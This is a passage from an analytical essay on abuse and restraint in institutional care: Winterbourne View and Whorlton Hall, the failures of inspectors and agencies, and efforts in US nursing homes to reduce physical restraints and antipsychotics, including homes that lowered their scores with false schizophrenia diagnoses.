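Wardhaugh and Wilding built their theory from known scandals, so it cannot show how many homes had the same features and never went wrong. Staffordshire offers a rough comparison, since Bottomley told Parliament that only four of its nineteen homes used pindown. All nineteen had the same senior managers and tight budget, so these cannot be the whole explanation. But the other fifteen could send their most difficult children to Hartshill Road, so some may have stayed calm partly because pindown existed.

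More money would not necessarily have produced good homes. Warwickshire had similar attitudes to residential care without Staffordshire's financial constraints, yet its last two children's centres became dumping grounds and closed in 1986, according to another summary in Therapeutic Care Journal.

Larger studies later compared good and bad homes directly. Sinclair and Gibbs (1998), in *Children's Homes*, studied 48 homes in England. Some had widespread bullying and low morale, while others were fairly peaceful and friendly, because of how they were funded, managed and run. Stein reports that the poor homes were badly managed, unstable and lacking in agreed goals, and that differences between the young people did not explain the gap. This supports the proposition about management. Brown, Bullock and colleagues, in *Conclusions*, a chapter on the cultures of children's homes, also found that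 some homes did better than others. No single factor explained the difference, and even homes that seemed well planned had failed.

The evidence on size is divided. King, Raynes and Tizard found that size made no difference to how child-centred a unit was. CYC-Net's *Residential settings, their size* (2010) notes that most comparative studies find no clear link between size and results for children, with Sinclair and Gibbs as the exception. Size may matter more for abuse. *Maltreatment by staff in residential care facilities* (2011) surveyed 1,324 adolescents in 32 Israeli settings, a quarter of whom reported physical maltreatment by staff. The adolescents reported more maltreatment in larger institutions and in those with a higher concentration of vulnerable young people, as Wardhaugh and Wilding would expect. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot show that size was the cause.

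The proposition about pressure has less support. Mathieu and Geoffrion (2023), in *Individual and environmental characteristics of residential workers using restraint and seclusion*, found no significant association between the use of these measures in youth treatment centres and workers' stress, fatigue or burnout. On psychiatric wards, several studies in the systematic review *Influence of nursing staff attitudes and characteristics* linked fewer staff to more coercion, but many found no link and a few found the opposite. Comparing individual workers can miss a pressure they all share, such as a reorganisation, so these results weaken the proposition but don't refute it.

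*The influence of residential workers social climate on the use of restraint* surveyed 198 workers in youth treatment centres at three points in time. Open communication within a team was associated with less restraint and seclusion, which fits Wardhaugh and Wilding's warning about closed organisations. But a stronger focus on common objectives and planning was associated with more. This result is the hardest to reconcile with their account, because they had regarded clear aims as a protection. Pindown suggests a reason, since its staff had eight planning documents, hundreds of written programmes and the clear objective of getting children under control.

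## Winterbourne View: why inspections and complaints failed to stop abuse

The government's inspectors had little chance to object to pindown because nobody told them about it. At Winterbourne View, a private hospital near Bristol for adults with learning disabilities and autism, outside agencies had nearly 150 chances to notice that something was wrong between January 2008 and May 2011, but staff went on assaulting patients until a television reporter filmed them.

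### What £3,500 a week paid for

Castlebeck, a company based in the north-east of England, opened Winterbourne View in December 2006. Its market research had suggested that a unit near Bristol would be profitable, and local NHS commissioners, the officials who buy care for patients, agreed. The hospital had 24 beds on two wards and held most of its patients under the Mental Health Act, which allows compulsory detention. It was meant to assess, treat and rehabilitate people, so stays should have been fairly short. The Department of Health's *Winterbourne View*, a summary of the government's response to the scandal, reports that the average stay was 19 months and that almost half the patients were more than 40 miles from their family or main carer.

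The local safeguarding board commissioned Margaret Flynn, an adult protection specialist, to write a Serious Case Review, an inquiry into what several agencies can learn from a failure. Flynn (2012) reported in *Winterbourne View Hospital* that fees averaged £3,500 a week per patient and that the hospital turned over £3.7 million in 2010. Castlebeck did not give her enough information to tell how much of this it spent there. The hospital's statement of purpose promised occupational therapy, speech therapy and psychology, but Flynn found only nursing and psychiatry. The staffing plan had eleven nurses and 31 support workers. The support workers needed no minimum training and followed no professional code. Staff worked twelve-hour shifts with no apparent time for a handover. Earlier scandals had often involved underfunded hospitals, but Winterbourne View's patients went without promised services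 even though the public paid high fees.

The BBC reporter took a job as a support worker and stayed for five weeks. He filmed colleagues wrestling patients to the floor, using water as a punishment and challenging patients to trials of strength they could not win. One worker said of a patient, "The only language she understands is force." The BBC broadcast the film on 31 May 2011, and the hospital closed on 24 June. Eleven people were convicted, and six went to prison, according to the Department of Health's *Transforming Care*.

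Some patients had already described the abuse. A man whom Flynn calls Tom telephoned his family every day and whispered about people being thrown to the floor and gagging on tablets and water. The family told the manager, who suggested that Tom would say anything to get home. Tom also rang the police, who did not believe him either.

### Five sets of warnings

The counts below come from Flynn, except the number of restraints, which comes from the Department of Health.

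| Who had the information | What they had | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| South Gloucestershire Council | 40 safeguarding alerts, which report possible abuse of an adult | Officials handled each alert as a separate case |
| Police | 29 contacts with the hospital | Officers relied too much on the hospital's account |
| Emergency departments | 78 visits by patients | Clinicians had no system to alert them to earlier visits |
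| The hospital | More than 500 restraints in 15 months | Staff apparently did not share the figures with outside agencies |
| Care Quality Commission, the national regulator | A whistleblower's email and the hospital's statutory notifications | Officials assumed that others were dealing with the email and did not follow up the notifications |

Few of these incidents would have proved much on their own. Most of the emergency visits followed epileptic seizures, accidents, injuries or self-harm, which can happen in a good hospital. Two visits a month from 24 patients might still have looked odd to someone who also knew about the police calls and the alerts, but nobody had a full list of the incidents.

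The whistleblower, a charge nurse called Terry Bryan, emailed the acting manager on 11 October 2010. He named staff who were aggressive and confrontational, described a delay in getting emergency treatment for a patient with cuts to the arm, and warned against herding patients with nothing to do into one sitting room. The email reached the council on 28 October and the regulator on 29 November. The council believed the acting manager was dealing with it. The regulator assumed Castlebeck or the council was, and never contacted Bryan. The email did not describe the abuse in the film, as Castlebeck later pointed out, but it named staff and gave reason to investigate.

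The way the NHS bought places made it harder to connect the warnings. Nine local NHS trusts sent patients, usually buying one place at a time on Castlebeck's own contract. The trusts could have taken their money elsewhere, but they knew little because no procedure required anyone to tell them about safeguarding alerts. The council received the alerts, but it had not placed or paid for any of the patients, so it had no contract to cancel.

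Each organisation was also reassured by the others. Castlebeck admitted that it became complacent because commissioners kept sending patients and reporting that those patients had improved. It also complained that the regulator should have pointed out its failings. The council assumed that staff followed Castlebeck's written policies, which Flynn agreed were impressive on paper. For the last 18 months the hospital had no registered manager, and the official registration still named someone who had left. The lack of accountability that Wardhaugh and Wilding saw within organisations existed here between organisations, and adding another agency might just have made the others less vigilant.

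### How restraint became evidence against patients

Castlebeck told the review that its patients were of a "considerably more difficult type" than usual. Anyone who believed this could see a long record of restraints as confirmation, since difficult patients would presumably need restraining more often. The company conceded that the number of restraints was high but thought the consultant psychiatrist had reviewed the incidents carefully. Its managers seem not to have asked how much of the difficulty the staff caused.

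This is Goffman's looping on a larger scale. Tom entered the hospital for assessment, tried to run home to his family and was then detained for treatment. Staff restrained another patient, Bill, 45 times in five months and told his family that he "enjoyed" it. While restraining him, they sometimes threatened that he would never go home if he kept behaving badly. Flynn found that staff rarely considered whether pain, past trauma or their own routines might be causing a patient's behaviour. She suggested that patients' anger and attempts to escape could be responses to the violence around them.

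Some of the patients were hard to look after. They assaulted staff and each other, and one man's family said that managing his behaviour was still a "huge problem" in his fifth assessment unit. Another man, Jack, later moved into his own flat near his family with 24-hour support, where he sometimes threatened violence but rarely carried it out. We can't tell from two cases how much of the trouble the hospital caused. It would have been better to compare how often different staff restrained the same patient, on different shifts and in earlier placements, because a total for the whole hospital doesn't show whether the violence came from patients or staff.

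Restraint also gave staff a way to explain an assault. Of nine reports to the police that a worker had harmed a patient, eight concerned restraint. Police secured a prosecution for one assault, which another member of staff had witnessed. Officials and staff gave patients' own accounts much less weight, dismissing them as products of incapacity, mental illness or a wish to leave. A patient who is being hurt will naturally want to leave, so citing that wish could discredit almost any true complaint.

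### From Ely to Winterbourne View

British inquiries had been finding similar problems for more than forty years. In 1967 a nursing assistant at Ely Hospital in Cardiff took allegations of cruelty and theft to a newspaper. The inquiry upheld many of them in its 1969 report, and the government set up a Hospital Advisory Service to visit long-stay hospitals. More inquiries followed, including at Farleigh, Whittingham, South Ockendon and Normansfield.

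John Martin compared these inquiries in *Hospitals in Trouble* (1984) and found isolation in nearly every case. Hospitals were remote, wards had little to do with each other, staff seldom saw how other places worked and many patients had few visitors. Leadership was weak, training was poor, and staff who complained often met hostility from colleagues. Martin was already using the phrase "corruption of care" for the way healing and relieving suffering gave way to order, quiet and cleanliness, which is close to drift toward control.

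Winterbourne View was isolated in many of the same ways, although it was small, modern and privately run. Its managers were far from headquarters, and its patients were far from home. Relatives could at first visit patients' rooms, but later had to stay in a visitors' lounge. Staff told Tom's family not to visit for the first month. They once barred Bill's family, saying this was punishment for his behaviour, but the family later suspected the real reason was that he had marks on him.

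Martin, like Wardhaugh and Wilding, drew on known scandals. After Winterbourne View, the regulator, the Care Quality Commission, looked more widely and inspected 150 services for people with learning disabilities. About half fell short of its standards, and staff often did not understand what counted as restraint. The Commission said it had found no evidence of abuse on the scale of Winterbourne View, but it was relying on inspections, which had failed to reveal the abuse there too.

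In 2024, New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry into Abuse in Care estimated that about 655,000 people had been in state or faith-based care between 1950 and 2019, and that around 200,000 of them had been abused. No register held these figures, so consultants estimated how many people had passed through each kind of care, adjusted for those who had been in more than one, and applied abuse rates from existing research. This gave a range of 114,000 to 256,000 people abused. A second method, which started from the claims people had made and adjusted for under-reporting, gave only 36,000 to 65,000. Both ranges are rough, and the choice between them depends largely on how many victims ever complain. The treatment of complaints at Winterbourne View is a reason to distrust the lower range.

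### Whorlton Hall

In 2019 the BBC's Panorama sent an undercover reporter into another private hospital, Whorlton Hall in County Durham, which had 17 beds for adults with learning disabilities and autism. The footage showed staff taunting, intimidating and restraining patients. The Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *Four support workers found guilty of ill-treating people with learning disabilities* (2023) reports that prosecutors brought 27 charges against nine workers, and that a jury found four of them guilty in April 2023.

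The regulator inspected Whorlton Hall seven times between 2015 and 2019, according to BBC News' *Whorlton Hall abuse*. Council safeguarding teams, NHS commissioners and others also made numerous visits in the last 16 months, according to The Independent's *NHS and care regulator missed care home abuse of vulnerable patients*.

The regulator, the Care Quality Commission, commissioned two reviews of its own conduct. One, by the former public official David Noble, examined what had happened to a critical report that the inspector Barry Stanley-Wilkinson wrote in 2015. Noble concluded that the regulator had been wrong not to publish it, and Stanley-Wilkinson called this a "missed opportunity" to prevent abuse, according to BBC News' *Whorlton Hall abuse* (2020). The regulator accepted Noble's recommendations but stressed that there had been no evidence of abuse in 2015. Publishing the report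 might still have prompted commissioners to ask questions before the abuse began or grew worse.

Glynis Murphy, a clinical psychologist, examined whether the regulator could have recognised the abuse at Whorlton Hall earlier. The Care Quality Commission's *CQC publishes independent review into its regulation of Whorlton Hall* (2020) summarises her finding that inspectors had followed their procedures. That is more worrying than if they had cut corners, because following the procedures more carefully would not have helped. A small group of staff had also deliberately misled the inspectors.

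The Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *CQC Releases Independent Review into Whorlton Hall by Prof. Glynis Murphy* lists several changes Murphy identified that might have exposed the abuse, including in-depth interviews with patients and families, closed-circuit cameras, and interviews with short-term staff who had left. Interviewing these former staff is inexpensive and probably underrated. They have seen ordinary shifts, have not had years to get used to them, and no longer depend on the manager for a job.

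The Care Quality Commission now warns of "closed cultures", meaning services whose poor culture puts people at risk of harm. One sign is a lack of open communication among staff, or between staff and the people they look after and their families. The regulator's *COVID-19 Insight 12* notes that such a culture can develop deliberately or unintentionally. The idea is useful because inspectors can look for conditions in which abuse goes unseen, such as locked-off bedrooms and unanswered complaints, even on a day when everyone behaves well. Some decent but badly run homes will show the same signs, so the signs justify a closer look but don't prove abuse.

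### What an inspector can see

When the Whorlton Hall film came out, the Care Quality Commission, the regulator, apologised for missing the abuse. In *Independent review into regulation of Whorlton Hall announced* (2019), it also said that most people were getting good care and that it acted on concerns from the public every day.

Inspectors can reasonably argue that abuse is hard to observe, because few workers will hit a patient in front of an outsider. Even if each of the seven inspections had lasted three days, inspectors would have been in the building for 21 days in about four years. They can check staffing, training, records and locked doors, but staff who want to deceive them can prepare the paperwork. They can also talk to patients, but patients may be too frightened to answer or may have difficulty speaking.

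Inspectors could see more by working undercover, but this would cost more. The undercover reporter at Winterbourne View spent five weeks there, and an inspector who did the same could cover about ten services a year. At that rate, the 150 services in the national programme would need about fifteen inspectors, which seems affordable beside fees of £3,500 a week, although covering every care home in England would be unrealistic. Inspectors would also have to deceive patients, and might have to watch someone being hurt without revealing their role. Long interviews, or independent visitors who come often enough for residents to trust them, would avoid some of these problems.

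The defence is stronger for Whorlton Hall than for Winterbourne View, where the agencies already had much of the information they needed. Telephoning Terry Bryan would have taken almost no effort. In 2008 a Mental Health Act Commissioner, who checked on detained patients, asked Castlebeck to respond to evidence of harmful restraint, and it did not. The company would have ignored the findings of further inspections too, unless somebody was prepared to stop sending it patients.

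### The promise to move people out

Flynn thought these hospitals should not exist, but she wanted more frequent and more thorough unannounced inspections for as long as they did. In December 2012 the government promised to review every placement by 1 June 2013 and to move everyone who would be better off in the community by 1 June 2014. The wording left room for argument about who would be better off, and in March 2015 about 2,900 people with learning disabilities or autism were still in such hospitals.

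In 2019 the NHS set a new target of halving the 2015 figure by March 2024, but the number fell by only about 30%, to 2,045 (The Herald, 2024). The next target was a cut of at least 10%, or about 200 people, in 2025/26 (Learning Disability Today, 2025). By August 2026 the total was 2,125 (Challenging Behaviour Foundation, *Transforming Care*, 2026). Part of the increase since 2024 may come from a change in counting, but there is still no sign of the promised fall. From the April 2026 data onward, NHS England's *Statistics on people with a learning disability and autistic people* (2026) includes some patients whom the old method missed at the end of a month.

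The total also combines two opposite trends. Since 2015, the number of people with learning disabilities in these hospitals has fallen from 2,295 to 885, while the number of autistic people without a learning disability has risen by more than 170%, though wider diagnosis may explain some of that rise. Restraint also continues. The Challenging Behaviour Foundation counts 8,670 restrictive interventions against people in both groups in July 2026, more than a third of them against children.

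NHS England reported that in July 2026, 315 patients had been in hospital for more than ten years, and only 18% of all patients had a date to leave. Another 210 had no clinical reason to be there, and most of those were waiting for suitable housing or social care. Hospitals were still admitting patients, with 130 admissions that month and 190 discharges to the community. Flynn had found no evidence that families in crisis were properly helped before their relatives went to Winterbourne View. One parent, who called the police as a last resort, told her, "Nobody was helping".

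## American nursing homes: restraint, sedation and the measures meant to reduce them

Outside agencies apparently never saw how often staff at Winterbourne View restrained patients, but American nursing homes have to send the federal government regular assessments of every resident. Since the late 1980s the government has used these assessments and inspections to press homes to use fewer belts and straps, and later fewer sedating drugs. Reported use of both has fallen a long way, but some homes lowered their drug figures by changing residents' diagnoses while the residents kept taking the same pills.

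### Why homes tied residents to beds and chairs

*Physical Restraint Use in the Hospital Setting* quotes the federal definition of a physical restraint as something that "restricts freedom of movement or normal access to one's body". In nursing homes, the restraint was typically a belt, a vest with straps, a chair with a fixed tray or a pair of bed rails.

Staff restrained people mainly to stop them falling. Capezuti, Strumpf and colleagues (1998) described a widespread belief that removing restraints would lead to more falls and injuries. Homes also feared lawsuits, according to the Center for Health Design. A family can more easily blame a home for a broken hip, which happens on a known date and shows on an X-ray, than for muscles that waste over months in a chair, which looks much like old age. Thin staffing probably made restraint more tempting, because one aide can watch far more people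 when they can't stand up.

Tinetti and colleagues (1992) tested the belief that restraints prevent injuries from falls. For a year they followed 397 residents of twelve Connecticut nursing homes, all of whom could get about and were unrestrained at the start. Staff later restrained 122 of them, 39 continually and the rest on and off. Falls seriously injured 17% of the restrained residents, compared with 5% of the 275 who were never restrained. After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of serious injury were about ten times higher for restrained residents, with a confidence interval of roughly 3 to 37.

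Staff did not assign restraints at random and presumably chose residents who looked unsteady. They may also have restrained some residents in response to a fall. In a hospital study, *Prevalence, Risk Factors and Outcomes Associated with Physical Restraint*, 22.5% of restrained patients had a fall, on average 19 hours before the restraint began. The tenfold figure also rests on only 36 injuries, and without the adjustment the odds were less than four times higher. The gap nearly disappeared among the 92 residents who fell more than twice, with serious injuries in 20% of the restrained and 16% of the unrestrained.

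So the study can't prove that restraint causes injuries. But if belts worked well, Tinetti and colleagues should have found some sign of protection, and they found none. A belt could also plausibly do harm, since people get hurt struggling out of one and are weaker when it comes off.

### The 1987 law

The Nursing Home Reform Act of 1987, which took effect in 1990, gave residents the right to be free from restraints used for discipline or for the convenience of staff. The law also covered antipsychotic drugs, under the name "chemical restraints". It set up the system of resident assessments and regular inspections, in which inspectors could cite homes for violations.

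Before the law, an estimated 40% of residents were in physical restraints. Some homes were slow to change. In a trial that Evans and colleagues published in 1997, staff in the comparison home were still restraining more than 40% of residents, according to *The Effectiveness of Educational Training or Multicomponent Programs*, a review of such trials. More recent studies give much lower figures for the United States. *Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes*, a review of studies from several countries, found rates from 1.9% in the United States to 84.5% in Spain. Countries probably differ in what they count as restraint, particularly bed rails, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

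According to the review, the American law helped reduce the use of physical restraints. The law was easier to enforce against restraints than against sedation because any visitor can see a belt, but an inspector can't tell by looking whether a drowsy resident is ill, tired or sedated.

### From belts to antipsychotics

Antipsychotics treat schizophrenia and similar illnesses, but they can also make people quiet. Crystal, Jarrín and colleagues (2020) report in *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes Campaign* that antipsychotic use in nursing homes fell after the 1987 law, then rose again in the late 1990s and 2000s as doctors took up newer drugs that they thought were safer. By the end of 2011, 23.9% of long-stay residents without schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease were taking an antipsychotic.

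The newer drugs were not safe for people with dementia. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combined the results of 17 placebo-controlled trials with 5,106 patients in total. Most of the trials lasted only two or three months. About 4.5% of the patients on antipsychotics died, compared with 2.6% on placebo, or roughly two extra deaths for every hundred people treated. In 2008 the agency put its most serious warning on every antipsychotic. Crystal and colleagues report that these warnings had a limited effect on prescribing.

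In 2012 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees nursing homes, launched a campaign with states, homes and advocacy groups. They trained staff to respond to distress in other ways, gave inspectors new guidance and published each home's antipsychotic rate. From 2015 that rate also counted toward the home's star rating, which families use to choose between homes. The national antipsychotic rate fell to 14.3% by mid-2019.

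Most of this decline was probably real. *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) also counted prescriptions, and reports that antipsychotic use fell from 31% in 2011 to 22% in 2019. That drop of nine percentage points is close to the official one, and new diagnoses could not have produced it because the count included residents whatever their diagnosis. Prescribers also seem to have become more selective, since use fell less among residents with recorded physical aggression than among others.

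Residents who did start an antipsychotic stayed on it nearly as long as before. *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration* followed 43,668 new courses of treatment in residents with dementia. In the first six months, the average time on the drug fell only from about 126 days to about 121.

Meanwhile, other drugs partly replaced those being reduced. Between 2011 and 2019, the share of residents prescribed an anticonvulsant, an epilepsy drug that can also dampen behaviour, rose from 28% to 40%. The measure did not include these drugs. The University of Michigan's *Good news, bad news on risky medication use in nursing homes* describes a similar switch in veterans' homes, where antipsychotic and anti-anxiety prescriptions fell but staff turned to other behaviour-changing drugs with little evidence to support their use.

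The watchdog also found that about 80% of residents had a prescription for some psychotropic drug, meaning one that acts on the mind, in every year of the period. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because the category includes antidepressants, and a resident who takes one stays in the 80% even if a doctor stops her antipsychotic. The watchdog also did not read medical records, and some of the anticonvulsants may have been for nerve pain or seizures. Some substitution did occur, but not with every type of drug. Crystal and colleagues found that the use of sedative-hypnotics, which people most expected to replace antipsychotics, fell by 43% between 2011 and 2016.

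Nurse staffing made a modest difference to drug use. In homes where registered nurses spent 15 minutes or less a day on each resident, 81% of residents had psychotropic prescriptions, compared with 75% where they spent more than an hour. Crystal and colleagues found less antipsychotic use in homes with more registered nurses, but no link with the number of aides. This fits King, Raynes and Tizard's finding that extra staff do little by themselves.

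### How a diagnosis improves a score

Regulators can't easily observe whether a drug is right for a resident, so they track the rate of antipsychotic use, which Lucas, Bowblis and colleagues (2019) describe in *PUBLIC REPORTING OF NH ANTIPSYCHOTIC USE* as a proxy for inappropriate use. The proxy is useful as long as the two rise and fall together. Once a home's reputation depends on the rate, staff have a reason to look for ways to lower it without reducing inappropriate use.

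The antipsychotic measure is the share of long-stay residents who take an antipsychotic, leaving out those with an excluding diagnosis. The exclusion is fair, since a home that takes in people with schizophrenia should not lose stars for treating them. But a home can also give the diagnosis to someone who doesn't have it, and that person is then left out of the count too.

A five-star home described in the 2022 report listed 36 residents as having schizophrenia in 2019. Medicare records supported the diagnosis for only three, and 29 of the 36 were prescribed antipsychotics. Suppose the home had 120 long-stay residents, ten others also took antipsychotics, and the three supported cases were among the 29.

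| What the home does | Residents on antipsychotics | Residents the measure counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only the three supported diagnoses | 39 | 36 of 117 | 30.8% |
| Adds 33 unsupported diagnoses | 39 | 10 of 84 | 11.9% |
| Stops the drug for 26 residents instead | 13 | 10 of 117 | 8.5% |

The unsupported diagnoses cut the home's score by almost two-thirds, although the same 39 people still take the same drugs. That is about 85% of the improvement the home would get by taking 26 people off antipsychotics, which might take months of careful work with each person.

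### What the inspectors found

Nationally, the number of residents whom nursing homes reported as having schizophrenia, but whose Medicare records showed no matching diagnosis, rose from 6,465 in 2015 to 19,009 in 2019. More than three-quarters of the 2019 group had a prescription for an antipsychotic. The unsupported diagnoses were concentrated in certain homes, including 99 where at least a fifth of all residents had one. Of those 99 homes, 88% were run for profit.

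Records alone can't show why this happened, but some staff told inspectors. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) reviewed reports of 40 inspections from 2018 to 2021. One director of nursing said that everyone knew "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures". At another home, the reported antipsychotic rate fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff systematically added the diagnosis.

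Some homes routinely added schizophrenia diagnoses to residents' records. Their software flagged anyone who was on an antipsychotic without the diagnosis, and nurses then entered it. One nurse practitioner gave the diagnosis to dozens of residents in a single day. Company officials taught staff at two homes to use a "schizophrenia umbrella" that covered more than 200 conditions, including alcoholism, epilepsy and coma. Some homes also "corrected" assessments they had already submitted, replacing accurate information with false information.

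Staff objected. At one home, they said their director of nursing refused to sign off assessments until they had added the diagnoses. As in Staffordshire, the people closest to the residents had little say over what the organisation required of them, but here the pressure came from a metric the government had introduced to protect residents.

The false diagnoses also weakened other checks. A pharmacist has to review each resident's drugs every month and question any antipsychotic prescribed without a good reason, but a schizophrenia diagnosis counts as one. One medical director called a related diagnosis a "wastebasket" that satisfied the pharmacy. Families often didn't know about the diagnosis, so they couldn't dispute it. Staff sometimes attributed symptoms of an infection or another acute illness to schizophrenia before anyone had done the proper tests. Similarly, staff at Winterbourne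 View rarely considered whether pain might explain a patient's behaviour.

The watchdog chose these 40 inspections partly because they involved such problems, so they can't show how common the practice was, and researchers disagree about that. Brown University's *Brown Study Challenges Common Perceptions of Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* (2024) describes a study, led by Theresa Shireman, of 13,000 homes. Among new long-stay residents with dementia, the share with any of the three excluding diagnoses rose from about 2.2% but never passed 2.9%, and Shireman told McKnight's Long-Term Care News that homes had not resorted to "making up" diagnoses. But a study of nearly three million residents with dementia, reported by HMP Global Learning Network, found that schizophrenia diagnoses increased after public reporting began. The University of Minnesota's *Schizophrenia diagnosis rises among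 Black nursing home residents* reports a significant increase among Black residents with dementia.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The national average can be low even if 99 homes have very high rates, and a study of new residents will miss diagnoses that staff add later. Shireman is probably right that most homes did not cheat, but the star ratings made the dishonest minority look better than their honest neighbours.

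Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, compared homes' reports with Medicare claims for 2018 and 2019. Only 54.8% of the schizophrenia reports had a matching claim from the previous year, and homes left out about 12% of the antipsychotic use in pharmacy claims. A missing claim doesn't prove a diagnosis is false, because some insurance data are incomplete. Even so, homes' errors tended to improve their scores.

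### Audits and the measure in 2026

CMS piloted audits of schizophrenia diagnoses in 2022 and made them routine in early 2023. Auditors ask for the records behind the diagnoses, and a home that fails has its star rating lowered. In the pilot, auditors found records that lacked a proper psychiatric evaluation and records of behaviour that came from dementia. The audits target homes with unusual figures. Shireman endorsed this approach in McKnight's Senior Living because it spares homes that behave well. Some homes that failed complained that they could not get the penalty lifted.

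Until 28 January 2026, the antipsychotic measure relied on what homes reported about the seven days before an assessment. Under the new rules, set out in CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025), it also draws on pharmacy and insurance claims, and a diagnosis excludes a resident from the measure only if claims support it. CMS calculated that the change would raise the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%. The increase roughly indicates how much antipsychotic use the old measure missed.

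Better data also brought new distortions. Provider Magazine's *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure*, written for the industry, gives the example of a resident with dementia who returns from hospital with an antipsychotic prescription. If the pharmacy fills it before the home can cancel it, the resident counts against the home for that quarter, even if its staff never give the drug. According to WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation*, CMS also found that it had wrongly counted some residents with a genuine history of schizophrenia, and it planned to correct their homes' ratings in April 2026. Such errors matter to residents too, because a home that loses stars for treating people with schizophrenia has a reason to turn them away.

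The measure still counts only antipsychotics, so a home can switch a resident to an anticonvulsant and improve its score. In 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that CMS publish its audit results, look for suspicious patterns across homes with the same owner, and make sure that families know about drugs and diagnoses. It lists all three recommendations as unimplemented.

### Trials of using less restraint

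Researchers have also tested whether homes can give up restraints without more people getting hurt. *Effect of a Guideline-Based Multicomponent Intervention on Use of Physical Restraints in Nursing Homes* (Köpke et al., 2012) reports a randomised trial in 36 German homes with about 4,400 residents. Half the homes held sessions for all their nurses, gave selected nurses further training and handed out information to relatives and guardians. Restraint in those homes fell from 31.5% of residents to 22.6% in six months, while in the other homes it went from 30.6% to 29.1%. Falls, fractures and prescriptions for psychotropic drugs did not differ significantly between the two groups, so staff don't seem to have replaced physical restraints with drugs.

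A later German trial by Abraham and colleagues (2019) found less encouraging results for an updated version of the programme and a shorter one. According to *The Effectiveness of Educational Training or Multicomponent Programs*, restraint fell by 2.8 percentage points with the updated version and 3.9 with the shorter one, compared with 1.2 in the homes that carried on as usual, so the programmes themselves may have achieved only two or three points. The odds of a fall-related fracture were 31% higher with the updated version and 11% higher with the shorter one. Both differences could easily be due to chance, but they could also reflect a real increase.

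The trial by Evans and colleagues had more striking results, but it compared only three homes. After a year, 43% of residents were restrained in the home that got no help, 19% in the home whose staff received training, and 14% in the home that also received expert advice on individual residents. With one home in each group, a good head nurse could account for much of the difference.

The current Cochrane review of restraint in long-term care, by Möhler and colleagues (2023), covers eleven studies. It concludes that programmes which change a home's policy and practice probably reduce the number of restrained residents by about 14%, and the number restrained with belts by nearly half, with little or no effect on falls. Results for staff training alone were inconclusive. A 14% reduction is small compared with the American decline, but the trials lasted months, while the American law has been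 in force for more than thirty years and inspectors enforce it.

### Bed alarms

Many homes and hospitals that gave up restraint belts use alarms that sound when someone gets out of a bed or chair. If a nurse hurries over each time and asks the person to sit down, the person may learn to stay put, even though an alarm seems milder than a belt because it doesn't stop them from standing up.

In *Effects of an Intervention to Increase Bed Alarm Use to Prevent Falls in Hospitalized Patients*, Shorr and colleagues (2012) studied more than 27,000 patients in 16 units of an American hospital. Half the units got training and support to use bed alarms. Alarm use in those units rose to about 64 days per 1,000 patient-days, compared with about two in the other units, but the training and support had no significant effect on falls, injuries or physical restraint.

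Later evidence is similar. A 2018 Cochrane review, summarised in *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, combined two hospital trials and estimated the risk of falling with an alarm at 0.93 times the risk without one. The plausible range was 0.38 to 2.24, which includes both a large benefit and serious harm. A more recent trial found that slightly more patients fell with wireless alarms, though this could also be chance. *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* (Considine, Berry and colleagues, 2023) notes that no randomised trial of alarms alone has shown a significant effect on falls.

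Alarms are still very common. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, a review of research in hospitals and care homes, reports that 90% of 140 nurse managers said their units used them. A study of 57 American hospitals found that alarm use depended on the unit's customs, not on the patient's risk of falling. In care homes that later tried to reduce their use, between 21% and 75% of residents had an alarm. AI fall detection may pick up movement more accurately, but an alert helps only if someone can arrive in time and knows what to do.

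### When a resident hits an aide

Some residents are hard to keep safe without drugs or barriers, and their carers get hurt. *Drugs Are Widely Used To Sedate Dementia Patients* (Rau, 2026) describes Marjorie Tingley, an 85-year-old in the dementia unit of a Michigan senior living community. On at least ten days in one month, she hit, kicked or elbowed aides who were helping her wash, dress or use the toilet. The facility asked her sons for permission to sedate her, and they resisted because of the risks. The family later sued, alleging emotional abuse and wrongful eviction. The facility described the drugs she received as "routine medication".

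The aides had a right to work without being kicked. But according to the logs, the incidents happened during intimate care. The conflict lasted as long as it took to change her clothes, while an antipsychotic acts all day. A different aide, a later bath or treatment for pain might have been enough, without the risk of death that an antipsychotic carries. These alternatives take time and staff who know the resident, so a home short of both may find that sedation is the only option it can manage.

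An antipsychotic may be reasonable for someone whose hallucinations terrify her, or who is about to injure a neighbour, despite two extra deaths per hundred people. In 2023 the FDA approved one antipsychotic, brexpiprazole, for agitation in Alzheimer's disease, with the same warning about deaths. But most aggressive residents don't seem to need these drugs. In 2016, after four years of the campaign, 62% of residents with recorded physical aggression were not taking an antipsychotic, though some of them may have been on another sedating drug or only mildly aggressive.

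A crisis may justify a few days or weeks on an antipsychotic, but residents who started one stayed on it for about four of the next six months, which is harder to defend. Doctors would answer most of the objections to sedation if they first looked for pain or infection, got informed consent from the resident or family, and set a date to stop.

The case for belts is weaker, since no good trial shows that they prevent serious injuries. But none of these trials tested locked doors, so their results don't help staff decide what to do about a man who keeps walking out into traffic.

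## Reform experiments: resident choice, small homes and life outside institutions

The restraint trials in nursing homes tested whether staff could take away something harmful. Other researchers have tested what happens when residents also regain something, such as a say over their day, a carer who knows them or a home outside the institution. Although the best-known of these experiments is among the weakest, the strongest offered foster families to half of a group of Romanian babies and toddlers in institutions. People still argue about whether that experiment should have happened.

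### A houseplant and a choice of film night

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that many nursing home residents were frail partly because they had almost nothing left to decide. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) describes their test at a home in Hamden, Connecticut. They chose two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a different treatment to each.

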